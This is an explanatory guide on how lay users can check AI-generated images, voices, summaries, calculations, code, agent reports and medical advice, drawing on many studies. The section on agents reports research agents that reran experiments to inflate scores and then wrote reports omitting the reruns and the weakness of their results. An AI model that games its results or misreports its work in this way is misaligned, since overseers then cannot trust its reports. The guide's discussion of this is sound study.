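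Since October 2026, anyone has been able to check a file on Google's SynthID Detector website. It is free but requires signing in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). It covers images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google says Apple will follow soon. Uploading a picture and reading the result should take about a minute. The site keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours, which is a small loss of privacy (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

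The Gemini app can also check for SynthID, but according to its help page, it recognizes only Google's own content. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that Gemini missed a watermark in a video if the user had first uploaded an unmarked image in the same chat. Several of its staff reproduced the error with other files. The standalone website is the better choice, and people who use Gemini are safer opening a new chat for each file.

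False alarms from SynthID are rare. Rijo reports that in Google DeepMind's own test of one version for images, the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images and found 99.7% of watermarks even after the worst alteration tested. So if the site finds a watermark, the user can be fairly confident that one of these companies' AI tools processed the file.

A picture that carries the mark isn't necessarily fake, because the mark can come from either creating or editing an image with AI. A real photograph of the flood could carry it because somebody used an AI tool to remove a lamppost. For video and audio, the site shows which segments carry the mark, which helps a little. For a still image, the user may need to find an earlier copy to see what changed.

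Other companies run their own checkers, each of which looks mainly for that company's marks. EBU (2026) describes tools from Meta and from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which accept uploads from the public. OpenAI has a page that reads both Content Credentials and SynthID in images, audio files and PDFs. A user who doesn't know which AI might have made a picture would have to try several checkers, at about a minute each.

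### Why a missing mark means little

Some marks don't survive ordinary editing. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) describes a Reuters test of 40 images from Meta's image generator. Meta's tool recognized all 40 originals but missed 22 after the reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. SynthID is sturdier but also has limits. EBU found that it missed a Google AI image that somebody had photographed from a screen.

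A missing AI label on a social media site is even weaker evidence that a picture is real. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labeling 67%. YouTube labeled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, dates the audit to March 2026 and says LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labeled everything from OpenAI. The results were weak partly because some companies don't read the marks that others add.

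Google's guidance on missing watermarks is inconsistent. On its Gemini help page, Google tells users that if Gemini detects no watermark, Google's AI didn't create or edit the file. On the same page, it acknowledges that a watermark may not survive many alterations, and Rijo quotes a warning on the detector website that a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI. The more cautious guidance is right, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that Google's AI wasn't used.

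A missing mark should lower the user's suspicion more when a larger share of AI pictures of that kind carry a readable mark. Suppose the user thinks there is a 50% chance that AI made the flood picture. If 40% of such AI pictures have a readable mark, finding none lowers the chance to about 38%. But someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no mark. If only 10% of deceptive AI pictures have a readable mark, finding none lowers the chance only to about 47%.

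More files should carry marks in future, because EU law has required labels on AI-generated and AI-modified content since August 2, according to EBU. But people who want to deceive will still have tools that don't mark their output, and EBU found programs on the web that claim to remove SynthID.

### Looking closely

Most people start by looking for signs of AI. This takes only a few seconds, but it is much less reliable than people tend to think.

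*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested whether 165 people could tell AI images from real photographs in a deliberately difficult set. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) showed 87 people silent clips of landscapes, historical scenes and films. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) tested 195 people on altered or generated videos, and *FakeParts* (2025) tested 80, concentrating on videos that AI had only partly changed.

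In *DF26*, the most current test, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make five-second silent clips of people speaking. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged these clips along with real ones and older deepfakes.

| Study | Material | People | AI files recognized | Real files recognized | Overall |
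|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | Images | 165 | – | – | 54% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Video | 87 | 57% | 64% | 60% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Video | about 118 | 53% | 76% | 64% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Video | 195 | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| *FakeParts* | Video | 80 | – | – | 75% |

Shykula and colleagues' participants had some ability to tell fake clips from real ones. They caught 53% of the fakes and called only 24% of the real clips fake, whereas guessing at that rate would have caught only 24% of the fakes. The paper's description of 53% as barely above chance is therefore too pessimistic. Participants did better on the older deepfakes, catching 70% to 75%, with about the same accuracy on real clips.

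Detection rates also varied widely between generators. People recognized about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6 as fake, but only 48% of those from Google's Veo 3.1. They recognized just 25% of the clips that LTX 2.3, an open model, had animated from a real still. Since they also called 24% of real clips fake, the LTX clips were practically indistinguishable from real footage.

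Google's help page still advises users to look for garbled text, errors in hands and teeth, inconsistent shadows and unnatural repeating patterns. Such mistakes are still a reason for suspicion. For example, a shop sign in no known alphabet would be hard to explain if the picture of the flooded street were real. But a picture without such mistakes could easily be AI-generated, and users who hunt for oddities also find them in real files.

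Sarfraz and colleagues came close to testing this advice on video. They told participants to rely on visual clues such as jerky motion and strange edges, and let them replay each clip as often as they liked. Participants still recognized only 43% of the clips that Veo 3, a 2025 model, made from text descriptions. They also mistook about half of the real landscape clips for AI-generated ones.

Clues can also stop working when a new version of a model comes out. In the same study, people recognized 79% of clips that an earlier LTX model had animated from stills, compared with 25% for LTX 2.3 in the later study. The clips and participants differed, so the newer model probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

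Practice helps somewhat. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that US government analysts were better at telling AI images from real ones after a 30-minute lesson with 57 examples. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people recognized 42% of AI images before seeing examples and 56% after, while their score on real images rose from 78% to 82%. They still missed almost half of the AI images. The analysts' lesson dates from 2024, and anyone who learned to spot fakes then would presumably need a new lesson for today's generators.

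Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, people judged deepfakes less accurately than real videos but were equally confident about both.

Voices are at least as hard to check. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time. People did worse than chance on the 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026). They listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, which speech generators can now imitate.

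### Detectors, and why a flagged picture is often real

Some detectors look for statistical traces that generators leave in pixels or in the movement between frames, so they don't need a provenance mark. In principle, they can catch fakes made with any company's generator, including fakes whose makers have removed the watermark.

Detectors often fail on fakes from generators they weren't trained on. Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent research detectors, scoring each on the percentage chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. A perfect detector scores 100, and random guessing scores 50. On a collection of older deepfakes, the nine scored between 76 and 94. On the new clips, they scored between 44 and 70, and the best detector on the older collection fell to 50.

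The problem was largely old training data, since all nine detectors had been trained on a collection of fakes published in 2019. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from one newer generator, its scores rose to 93 or more on three commercial generators that weren't in its training data. But training it on clips from another generator lowered its average score. The traces detectors find aren't always visible to people, since LTX 2.3's animated stills fooled people most but were among the easier clips for several detectors.

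These were research programs, and a commercial detector trained on more recent data may do much better. Lay users can't easily find out what data a website's detector was trained on. The EBU tried a demonstration of Nvidia's new video detector, which doesn't rely on watermarks, and got mixed results.

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. If 50 of 1,000 pictures are fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real pictures will flag 45 fakes and about 48 real ones. Only about 49% of the flagged pictures are fake.

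The table repeats this calculation for other ways of checking. The second row uses the best detector's score on the new clips, at the setting where the percentage of fakes it misses equals the percentage of real clips it wrongly flags. The third row uses people's judgments of the same clips. The last row assumes that 40% of fakes carry a readable watermark and that 0.1% of real files trigger a false alarm.

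| Check, on 1,000 files with 50 fakes | Fakes flagged | Real files flagged | Chance that a flagged file is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 90% catch rate, 5% false alarms | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| Best detector in *DF26* (64% and 36%) | 32 | 341 | 9% |
| People in *DF26* (53% and 24%) | 26 | 228 | 10% |
| Watermark check | 20 | 1 | 95% |

The watermark check misses more fakes than any other check, but its positive results are far more trustworthy. It therefore makes sense to look for a watermark first and treat a detector's verdict as a hint.

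These calculations apply to people who run every picture through a detector. Most people check only pictures that already seem doubtful, and a larger share of those are fake. If half of them are fake, a flag from the detector in the first row is right 95% of the time. The user therefore needs some idea of how likely the picture was to be fake before running the detector. The percentage a detector displays doesn't usually take account of that, so a "90% AI" result from a website doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the flood picture is fake.

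### Asking a chatbot about a picture

Chatbots can inspect a picture and search the web, but they can make serious errors when used to check images and videos. In the months before August 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims that they were about to publish fact checks on, and identified 39 major errors in five months. Many involved pictures and videos. Most of the models they asked wrongly identified an AI image of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real.

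Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published its article. Other models got the location wrong. ChatGPT claimed that a video of a fire in Glasgow matched footage an Israeli news outlet had posted on a particular date in 2024, and named the street in Tel Aviv. A lay user would probably take that much detail as a sign that the chatbot had found the original.

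Full Fact's analysis found 39 errors but doesn't state how many answers it checked, so the error rate is unknown. The companies also objected to the method. Full Fact had used developer access instead of the ordinary apps, and OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google said some of the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Google retested them after Full Fact had contacted it, when some of the fact checks may already have been online.

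Chatbots often improved once a fact check existed. All the models that had called the Ryanair picture real gave the right answer after Full Fact published its article. Chatbots do worse when nobody has published a fact check, as did the AI models in Wack's research on false news stories. They are therefore least useful for pictures of breaking news, when users most want help.

Asking where a picture first appeared, with a link, is better than asking "Is this real?" If the link leads to a copy from 2016, the user has the same proof as a reverse image search would have given. In the Glasgow case, a user could have tested ChatGPT's story in about a minute by asking for the Israeli post and comparing it with the video.

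### When a familiar voice asks for money

A phone call leaves no time for most of these checks. Suppose someone who sounds like the user's daughter calls from an unknown number, says she has had an accident and asks for $2,000. There may be no recording to upload, and listening carefully doesn't help much if people mistake most cloned voices for the real speaker's.

A user who gets a call that sounds like their daughter can hang up and call her on the number already in their contacts. For a call from a bank, they can use the number on the back of their card. It isn't safe to use a number the caller gave or to call back the number on the screen, which scammers can fake. The same check works for a video call or a voice message.

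A scammer who can copy the daughter's voice usually can't answer her phone. Calling her back should therefore keep working as a check as voice generators improve, unlike listening for odd pauses.

If the daughter answers and knows nothing about an accident, the first call was a scam. If she confirms the story, it was almost certainly genuine. If she doesn't answer, the user has learned nothing, but can try a friend or relative who may be with her. The check can fail if somebody has stolen her phone or taken over her number or account. In that case, it helps to ask a question whose answer has never been online, or to ask for a code word the family agreed on beforehand.

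The call takes perhaps two minutes, worth about 67 cents at the $20 an hour used earlier. If it catches nearly every scam, it is worth making even when only one such request in 3,000 is fake. A false alarm also does little harm, since a daughter who really has had an accident waits only a couple of minutes longer.

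## Checking advice, summaries, calculations and code

Many AI outputs can't be checked by confirming a single fact. A user can make a phone call to find out whether a daughter has had an accident, or look up a tax deadline on an official page, but no single page can show whether a summary of a lease is complete or whether advice about back pain is good.

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge "search goods", such as clothes, before they pay, but have to use "experience goods", such as restaurant meals, to judge them. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added "credence goods", whose quality buyers often can't judge even afterwards. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the driver usually can't tell whether the old part was faulty.

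Users can judge some AI outputs on sight and others only by using them. Still others, which economists call credence goods, are hard to judge even after use. The host of a party can see at once whether an invitation has the right tone. A cook finds out whether a recipe works by making it. Medical advice is often a credence good, because someone who follows advice for a sore throat and recovers can't tell whether the advice helped.

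One answer can also contain mistakes of different kinds. In the tax example, a user who pays in October discovers the mistake when the penalty notice arrives. If the chatbot also failed to mention a deduction worth $300, the user would probably never find out, because tax agencies don't usually write to people about deductions they missed. An accountant might spot both mistakes by reading the answer. So before relying on an output, a lay user can usefully ask how and when they would discover a mistake in it.

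### Summaries of a document the user has

Suppose a tenant gives a chatbot a 20-page lease and gets a one-page summary with the rent, the deposit, the notice period and the name of the company responsible for repairs. The tenant can search the lease for each number and name and read the sentence around it, which takes perhaps 20 seconds per item. This is the same as checking a citation, except the tenant already has the right document.

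It is best to start with numbers and names, because they are easy to search for and mistakes in them can be expensive. The tenant can then check a random sample of the other statements. If a summary has 20 statements and two are wrong, checking five at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one mistake, and checking ten raises that to 76%. If the tenant finds a mistake, the rest are worth checking too.

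None of these checks reveals what the chatbot left out. The lease might renew automatically for another year unless the tenant objects 60 days before it ends. If the summary omits that clause, the tenant can owe another year's rent even though every statement in the summary is correct. The same problem arose with ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor, because looking up every name on them would not have revealed the missing ones.

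A user can rule out a serious omission only by reading the whole lease. At about 10,000 words, that takes roughly 40 minutes, or $13 at the $20 an hour used earlier, and uses up most of the time the summary saved. A faster option is to check that the summary covers each heading in the lease, then search the lease for words such as "fee", "renew", "unless" and "except". This takes about three minutes and would probably turn up the renewal clause. It works less well on a meeting transcript, where there are no headings and people may have settled the important point in passing.

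A summary is therefore much safer for deciding whether to read a document than for deciding whether to sign it.

### Calculations and spreadsheets

Arithmetic is easier to check, because a lay user can often test a result without knowing the method that produced it. Suppose a chatbot gives $400 as the monthly payment on a five-year, $20,000 loan at 6% a year. The correct payment is $386.66.

A user can work out rough bounds in a few seconds. Without interest, the payment would be $20,000 divided by 60, or $333. If the borrower owed interest on the full $20,000 for all five years, it would be $433. The borrower pays the loan down gradually, so the true payment is between these numbers. This check would catch an answer of $40 or $3,866, but it would miss a wrong answer of $400.

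Running the calculation backwards catches the smaller mistake. In a spreadsheet, the user starts with $20,000, adds half a percent each month for interest, subtracts the payment, and copies the row down 60 times. With payments of $386.66, the balance ends within a dollar of zero. With payments of $400, it ends about $930 below zero, so the payment is too high. This takes about two minutes for someone who knows how to copy a formula.

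If the chatbot has built a spreadsheet, the user can also test it on a case with a known answer. The total repayment on a $20,000 loan repaid after one month at the same rate must be $20,100, so a formula that gives any other figure is wrong.

Mistakes are also common in totals. If the user adds $1,000 to the last expense in a list, the total should rise by exactly $1,000. If it doesn't, the formula may leave out that row, or the chatbot may have typed a number where a formula belongs. The user should repeat the test with a row in the middle and then restore the original numbers.

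These tests check the arithmetic, but the chatbot may have set up the calculation wrongly, for example by leaving out a $600 fee that the lender charges. The user can ask for a list of every assumption and compare each one with the loan contract.

Users can't check some assumptions against a document, such as the rate at which savings will grow. At 5% a year, $10,000 grows to about $43,000 after 30 years, but at 3% it grows to only about $24,000. Changing the rate and watching the result takes half a minute, and it at least shows the user how much a retirement plan depends on the assumed rate.

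### Code that works but isn't safe

A lay user can test a small program by running it on inputs with known results. Someone who wants a program to rename 3,000 holiday photos by date can copy ten of them into a new folder, run the program there, and compare the new names with the dates. The test is more useful if it includes awkward cases, such as two photos taken in the same second or one with no date. It takes perhaps five minutes, and because it uses copies, a mistake does no damage.

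Security is much harder to test this way. Suppose a volunteer at a sports club asks a chatbot to code a web page where members can look up their contact details by entering their membership number. The volunteer enters 1041 and sees the right details. Five friends try their own numbers and see the right details too. But any visitor can enter 1042 and read a stranger's home address, because the program never checks who is asking.

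The volunteer could find this flaw by trying to misuse the page, but others are harder for a lay user to find. For example, a badly written program may insert whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. A visitor might then be able to get every member's record by typing part of a database command. Someone who tests the page only with names won't discover this, because names produce the expected result.

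Ordinary tests show that a program works correctly on the inputs someone tried. Security depends on how it handles every possible input, and an attacker will look for inputs nobody tested. For some programs, a computer can check a proof that covers every input, but everyday code rarely comes with such a proof.

Companies with professional programmers also struggle to check AI-written code. Murray describes how people review it line by line, although AI systems now produce more than one person can realistically audit, and how the code often ships anyway. Asking a second AI to look for security holes takes a minute and may find some, but it can miss the same flaws as the first, so if it finds no problems, that is weak evidence that the code is safe.

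Limiting the possible damage is usually easier for a lay user than establishing that the code is secure. A photo-renaming program can do little harm if it runs offline on the user's own computer and works on copies of the files. For a page that holds other people's addresses or takes payments, the club should use an established membership service or pay a programmer to review the code.

### When an agent says it has finished

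AI agents carry out tasks themselves, such as booking a flight or editing files. They usually finish with a written report, but reading it is a poor substitute for looking at what they did.

The research group Epoch AI ran into this problem when it tested whether agents could do AI research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on specialized chips to invent a better way to train AI models. When they made little progress, both reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model).

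Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Both described the new methods in detail but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already existed, or both. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reader looking for false sentences would therefore have found few, and the researchers had to check each result themselves.

Newer models have since replaced both, but GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI tested later, also left out that it had based its method on existing work. These results show that an agent can write a detailed and confident report about work that achieved very little. Research is an unusually hard task, so we can't infer from them how often agents misreport a hotel booking.

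A lay user can check the results of everyday tasks done by an AI agent. For a flight, the user can enter the booking code on the airline's website and check the name, date and airports. For a payment, the user can check the recipient and amount in the bank's app. The user can also open a file the agent says it saved, or read an email in the "sent" folder. Each check takes about a minute and would reveal a task that the agent never completed.

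Confirming that an agent completed a task doesn't show whether it chose well. It can book a real flight that costs $150 more than a similar one, though the user can discover this with one search for the same date. Unwanted side effects are harder to find because the user doesn't know where to look. An agent that adds a dentist's appointment to a calendar might delete another appointment to make room. Looking through the calendar's trash helps, but it is safer to give the agent a spending limit and access only to what it needs.

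Agents can also finish only part of a job, even when the result looks complete. Epoch AI tested the best models available to it on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and scored the results by the standards it applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Users who write their request as a numbered list can check the result item by item, which makes omissions easier to notice.

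### Medical advice, and what gets lost in conversation

A lay user can't run a test on medical advice and often can't see its effect, but people still rely on it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those who use AI this way, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

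Bean and colleagues tested that decision in a randomized trial with 1,298 people in Britain and ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Some used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a web search.

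The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. According to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*, the models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them. People with chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at identifying the condition.

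The gap was about 60 percentage points for identifying the condition but only about 12 for deciding what to do. Even a user who described everything perfectly and followed the advice would have chosen the wrong action 44% of the time, so better communication could have solved only part of the problem.

About half the mistakes appeared to be user error, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), though this figure may rest on only the 30 or so conversations that the team studied in detail. One participant reported severe stomach pains but left out details of their severity, location and frequency. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but a full description would probably have led it to suggest gallstones.

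Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain. The one who wrote "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, and the one who wrote "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room.

One of the researchers, a family doctor, writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that chatbots often mentioned the right condition, but participants didn't always notice or remember it. Participants also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones when they appeared together.

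Doctors ask questions to fill in missing details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which doctors read the referral letter and questioned the patient, after which their diagnosis agreed with the final one in 66 of 80 cases. A lay user can tell the chatbot to ask about anything relevant before giving advice. The user can also ask again in a new chat with different wording, which takes another minute or two. If the two answers differ in urgency, it is safer to act on the more urgent one.

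### Do newer tools and other designs do better?

All three models in the Oxford trial are now old, and current ones should have better medical knowledge. However, a smaller trial suggests that removing the conversation isn't enough. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each of 600 people in Germany one real patient's description of symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treating the problem themselves, then saw advice and chose again.

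The researchers had entered the full description themselves, so participants couldn't leave anything out. Even so, people who saw ChatGPT's advice were right 54.8% of the time before seeing it and 54.2% after. Those who saw advice from Ada, an app built to assess symptoms, improved from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada had got 19 of the same 27 cases (70%) right in earlier tests, so its users made most of the improvement they would have made by always following it. It is less clear whether they would have done as well if they had entered the symptoms themselves.

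Cotte and colleagues also report encouraging results, summarized by Cheng (2026) for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine. They studied patients' intentions and the care they received after using an AI symptom assessment platform. Patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. A tool made for assessing symptoms seems better than a general chatbot, although these studies tested only particular products.

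A tool designed for health advice can still give bad advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool recognized classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of emergencies overall it recommended care that wasn't urgent enough. In borderline cases, its advice changed much more often, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. Users therefore have reason to leave out other people's reassurance when they describe their symptoms.

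### Can readers spot wrong medical advice?

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot answers about common health problems, ten of them accurate and five wrong. Participants judged the wrong answers inaccurate 58% of the time on average, and judged 14% of the accurate ones inaccurate. The table shows the five wrong answers.

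| Wrong advice about | Judged inaccurate | Neutral | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Child with high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |

Participants did worst on chest pain and on headache with visual disturbance, both of which can signal a serious condition. But each topic had one wrong answer, so the differences may reflect how each answer was written more than the topic. Participants who felt more confident about understanding health information didn't trust the advice significantly more or less than others.

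These results may overstate how well lay readers can judge AI answers. The researchers asked an AI system to write deliberately inaccurate answers, which may be easier to spot than accidental mistakes. They also labeled the answers accurate or inaccurate themselves, without a clinician. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants couldn't tell AI answers from doctors' answers and rated even low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'.

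Researchers led by Penn State found in 2026 that chatbots answered everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy. As a rough estimate, if 24 of 100 answers are wrong and lay users who only read the answers judge them as well as Denecke and Gabarron's participants did, they will reject about 14 of the wrong answers and accept the other 10. They will also reject about 10 of the 76 right ones.

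With legal and financial advice, too, users can check the facts and arithmetic, but assessing the judgment behind the advice takes someone who has seen many similar cases. A tenant can look up the deadline for suing a landlord but can't easily judge whether to accept an $800 settlement offer, because a tenant who accepts never learns what a court would have awarded. An investor who follows a chatbot's advice and sees the shares rise may have been lucky.

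### Asking an expert

An expert can turn a credence good into something closer to a search good. Some expert help is free. Pharmacists answer questions about medicines, many health insurers run nurse hotlines, and legal aid offices help people who qualify. Other experts charge by the hour, and fully reviewing a long AI answer can take them longer than answering the question from scratch.

Asking a professional a narrow question costs less than having them review everything. Suppose an accountant charges $300 to review an entire tax plan written by a chatbot, but $50 to answer whether a filing extension also postpones payment. The plan has a 9% chance of containing a $5,000 mistake, an expected loss of $450, and the accountant catches any mistake in what they review.

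If 80% of that risk comes from the claim about payment, the narrow question removes $360 of expected loss for $50. The full review costs $250 more and removes only another $90, so it isn't worth the extra money. If the claim accounts for 20% of the risk, the narrow question removes $90 and the full review another $360, so the full review is better. The two options are equally good when about 44% of the risk comes from the payment claim.

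The narrow question therefore works best when the user knows what could go wrong. Lay users often don't, just as participants in the Oxford trial didn't know which symptoms to mention. Users can partly solve this by briefly describing their situation and asking the expert whether anything important is missing. For example, an accountant who hears that the user sold a house last year may raise a more expensive problem than the one the user asked about.

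AI can help people prepare such questions. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 US adults either an ordinary chatbot or one of two versions of an AI agent designed to prepare people for a doctor's visit. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians also rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient. The survey came right after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the visits went better. But a list of questions for a doctor is fairly safe to get from an AI, since the doctor can correct a bad one.

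Experts make mistakes too, and giving them AI doesn't necessarily help. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* describes a 2024 trial in which access to an AI model didn't significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, even though the model did well alone. Experts may also profit from what they recommend. A mechanic who makes money on the repair has a reason to recommend it, so it can be worth paying someone else just for the diagnosis.

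### Trying it on a small scale, or waiting

Users who can easily undo a decision may not need to know whether the advice behind it is right. They reduce the loss from each mistake rather than catching more of them. Someone with a new cleaning method for a $1,000 sofa can try it on a hidden patch. Someone about to send $2,000 to a builder can send $1 first and ask the builder to confirm that it arrived. Someone with a new AI-written budget spreadsheet can keep using the old one alongside it for a month.

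A small trial helps only if it gives a clear result. A month of good returns is weak evidence for an investment strategy, because the returns may be mostly luck. Better sleep in the week after starting a supplement could have many causes. Trials are also no use when the harm takes years to appear, as with a badly drafted will.

Waiting can serve the same purpose. Someone who puts off signing a contract until Monday has time to call a lawyer, and a real opportunity will usually still be available then. But a delay can cause the loss the user wants to avoid, as when a tenant misses a deadline for suing a landlord.

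ChatGPT Health misjudged some emergencies, telling patients with a life-threatening complication of diabetes, or whose breathing was about to fail, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. An unnecessary trip to the emergency room can take several hours and, in the United States, lead to a large bill, but staying at home with symptoms this serious can be fatal. A lay user who has severe symptoms and can't check a chatbot's reassurance should therefore call a doctor or an ambulance at once.

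## Why people stop checking

Most people don't check the answers they get from AI, even though they tend to agree that checking is their job. How much this matters depends on the answer. A mistake about the plot of a film does little harm, but false reassurance about severe symptoms could be fatal.

### How often people check

The best evidence comes from logs, because they record what people do when no researcher is asking them to be careful. For *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Pew Research Center, a nonprofit with no stake in web traffic, analyzed the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on one of the summary's sources in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

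Longer searches and searches phrased as questions produce summaries more often, which could explain part of this difference. But *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) adjusted for the type of search and each person's habits, and still found that people clicked less when there was a summary. It doesn't claim that the summaries caused this.

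People rarely follow links from ChatGPT either. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) studied browsing on US desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. People followed a link to another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google searches. About three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit to another website from it over the ten months.

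Google users often have to open a page to get an answer, whereas ChatGPT supplies the answer itself, sometimes without searching the web. These figures therefore don't mean that Google users check six times as often. Some people who follow a ChatGPT link are also shopping rather than checking an answer.

Click logs also miss people who check by typing a new search or asking a friend. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead examined users' replies to claims or recommendations that could be checked, across 368,644 exchanges. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. An AI model labeled the exchanges, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and disputes it identified.

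This figure is much higher than the click rates, partly because it leaves out every answer that got no reply. It also counts weak checks such as "Are you sure?" Users questioned answers very unevenly. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. Yazan and colleagues saw a similar split in their experiment, where many people used sources other than AI either for every question or for none.

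People may not open sources even when asked to judge an answer's accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 undergraduates answers from nine AI systems and told them to evaluate the answers' accuracy. The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every system. The rates were highest with ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and about 12% for clicking. Twelve students are far too few to estimate a general rate, and the researchers recorded only mouse movements, so they would have missed a student who read a link's title without touching it.

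Surveys give higher figures, but they depend on respondents' memory and honesty. In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), based on an April survey in the US and Britain, 89.5% of chatbot users said checking was fully or mostly their responsibility. Only 29.9% said they checked regularly, and 35.5% said they rarely or never did. F-Secure sells security software, so it benefits if people worry about this gap. Elsewhere on the page, it describes the 35.5% as people who rarely or never check answers "that sound confident", so the question may not have covered all answers.

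*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot and may have an interest in finding that its users are careful. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 8.5% of respondents reported rarely verifying. The sample and the wording of the question evidently affect the results a great deal.

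People also seem to overestimate how often they click. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a study that the polling company Ipsos ran for the AOP, a trade body for British publishers. These publishers lose income when readers don't visit their sites. Among people shown a Google search with an AI summary, 34% said they would click on at least one media link, as did 26% of ChatGPT users. Pew's 1% comes from another country and counts visits rather than people, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

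### What prompts a check

People mostly check an answer when it surprises them or when a mistake would have serious consequences. *Where Information Comes From*, by the Center for News, Technology and Innovation, reports both triggers from interviews with people in the US and India who used chatbots at least weekly. Some confirmed legal procedures on government or law firm websites but did little to check answers that felt right. The interviews can't show how common either habit is.

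One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) described being more likely to check an answer if a mistake would have a bigger impact, if the answer seemed illogical, or if they knew too little to judge it themselves.

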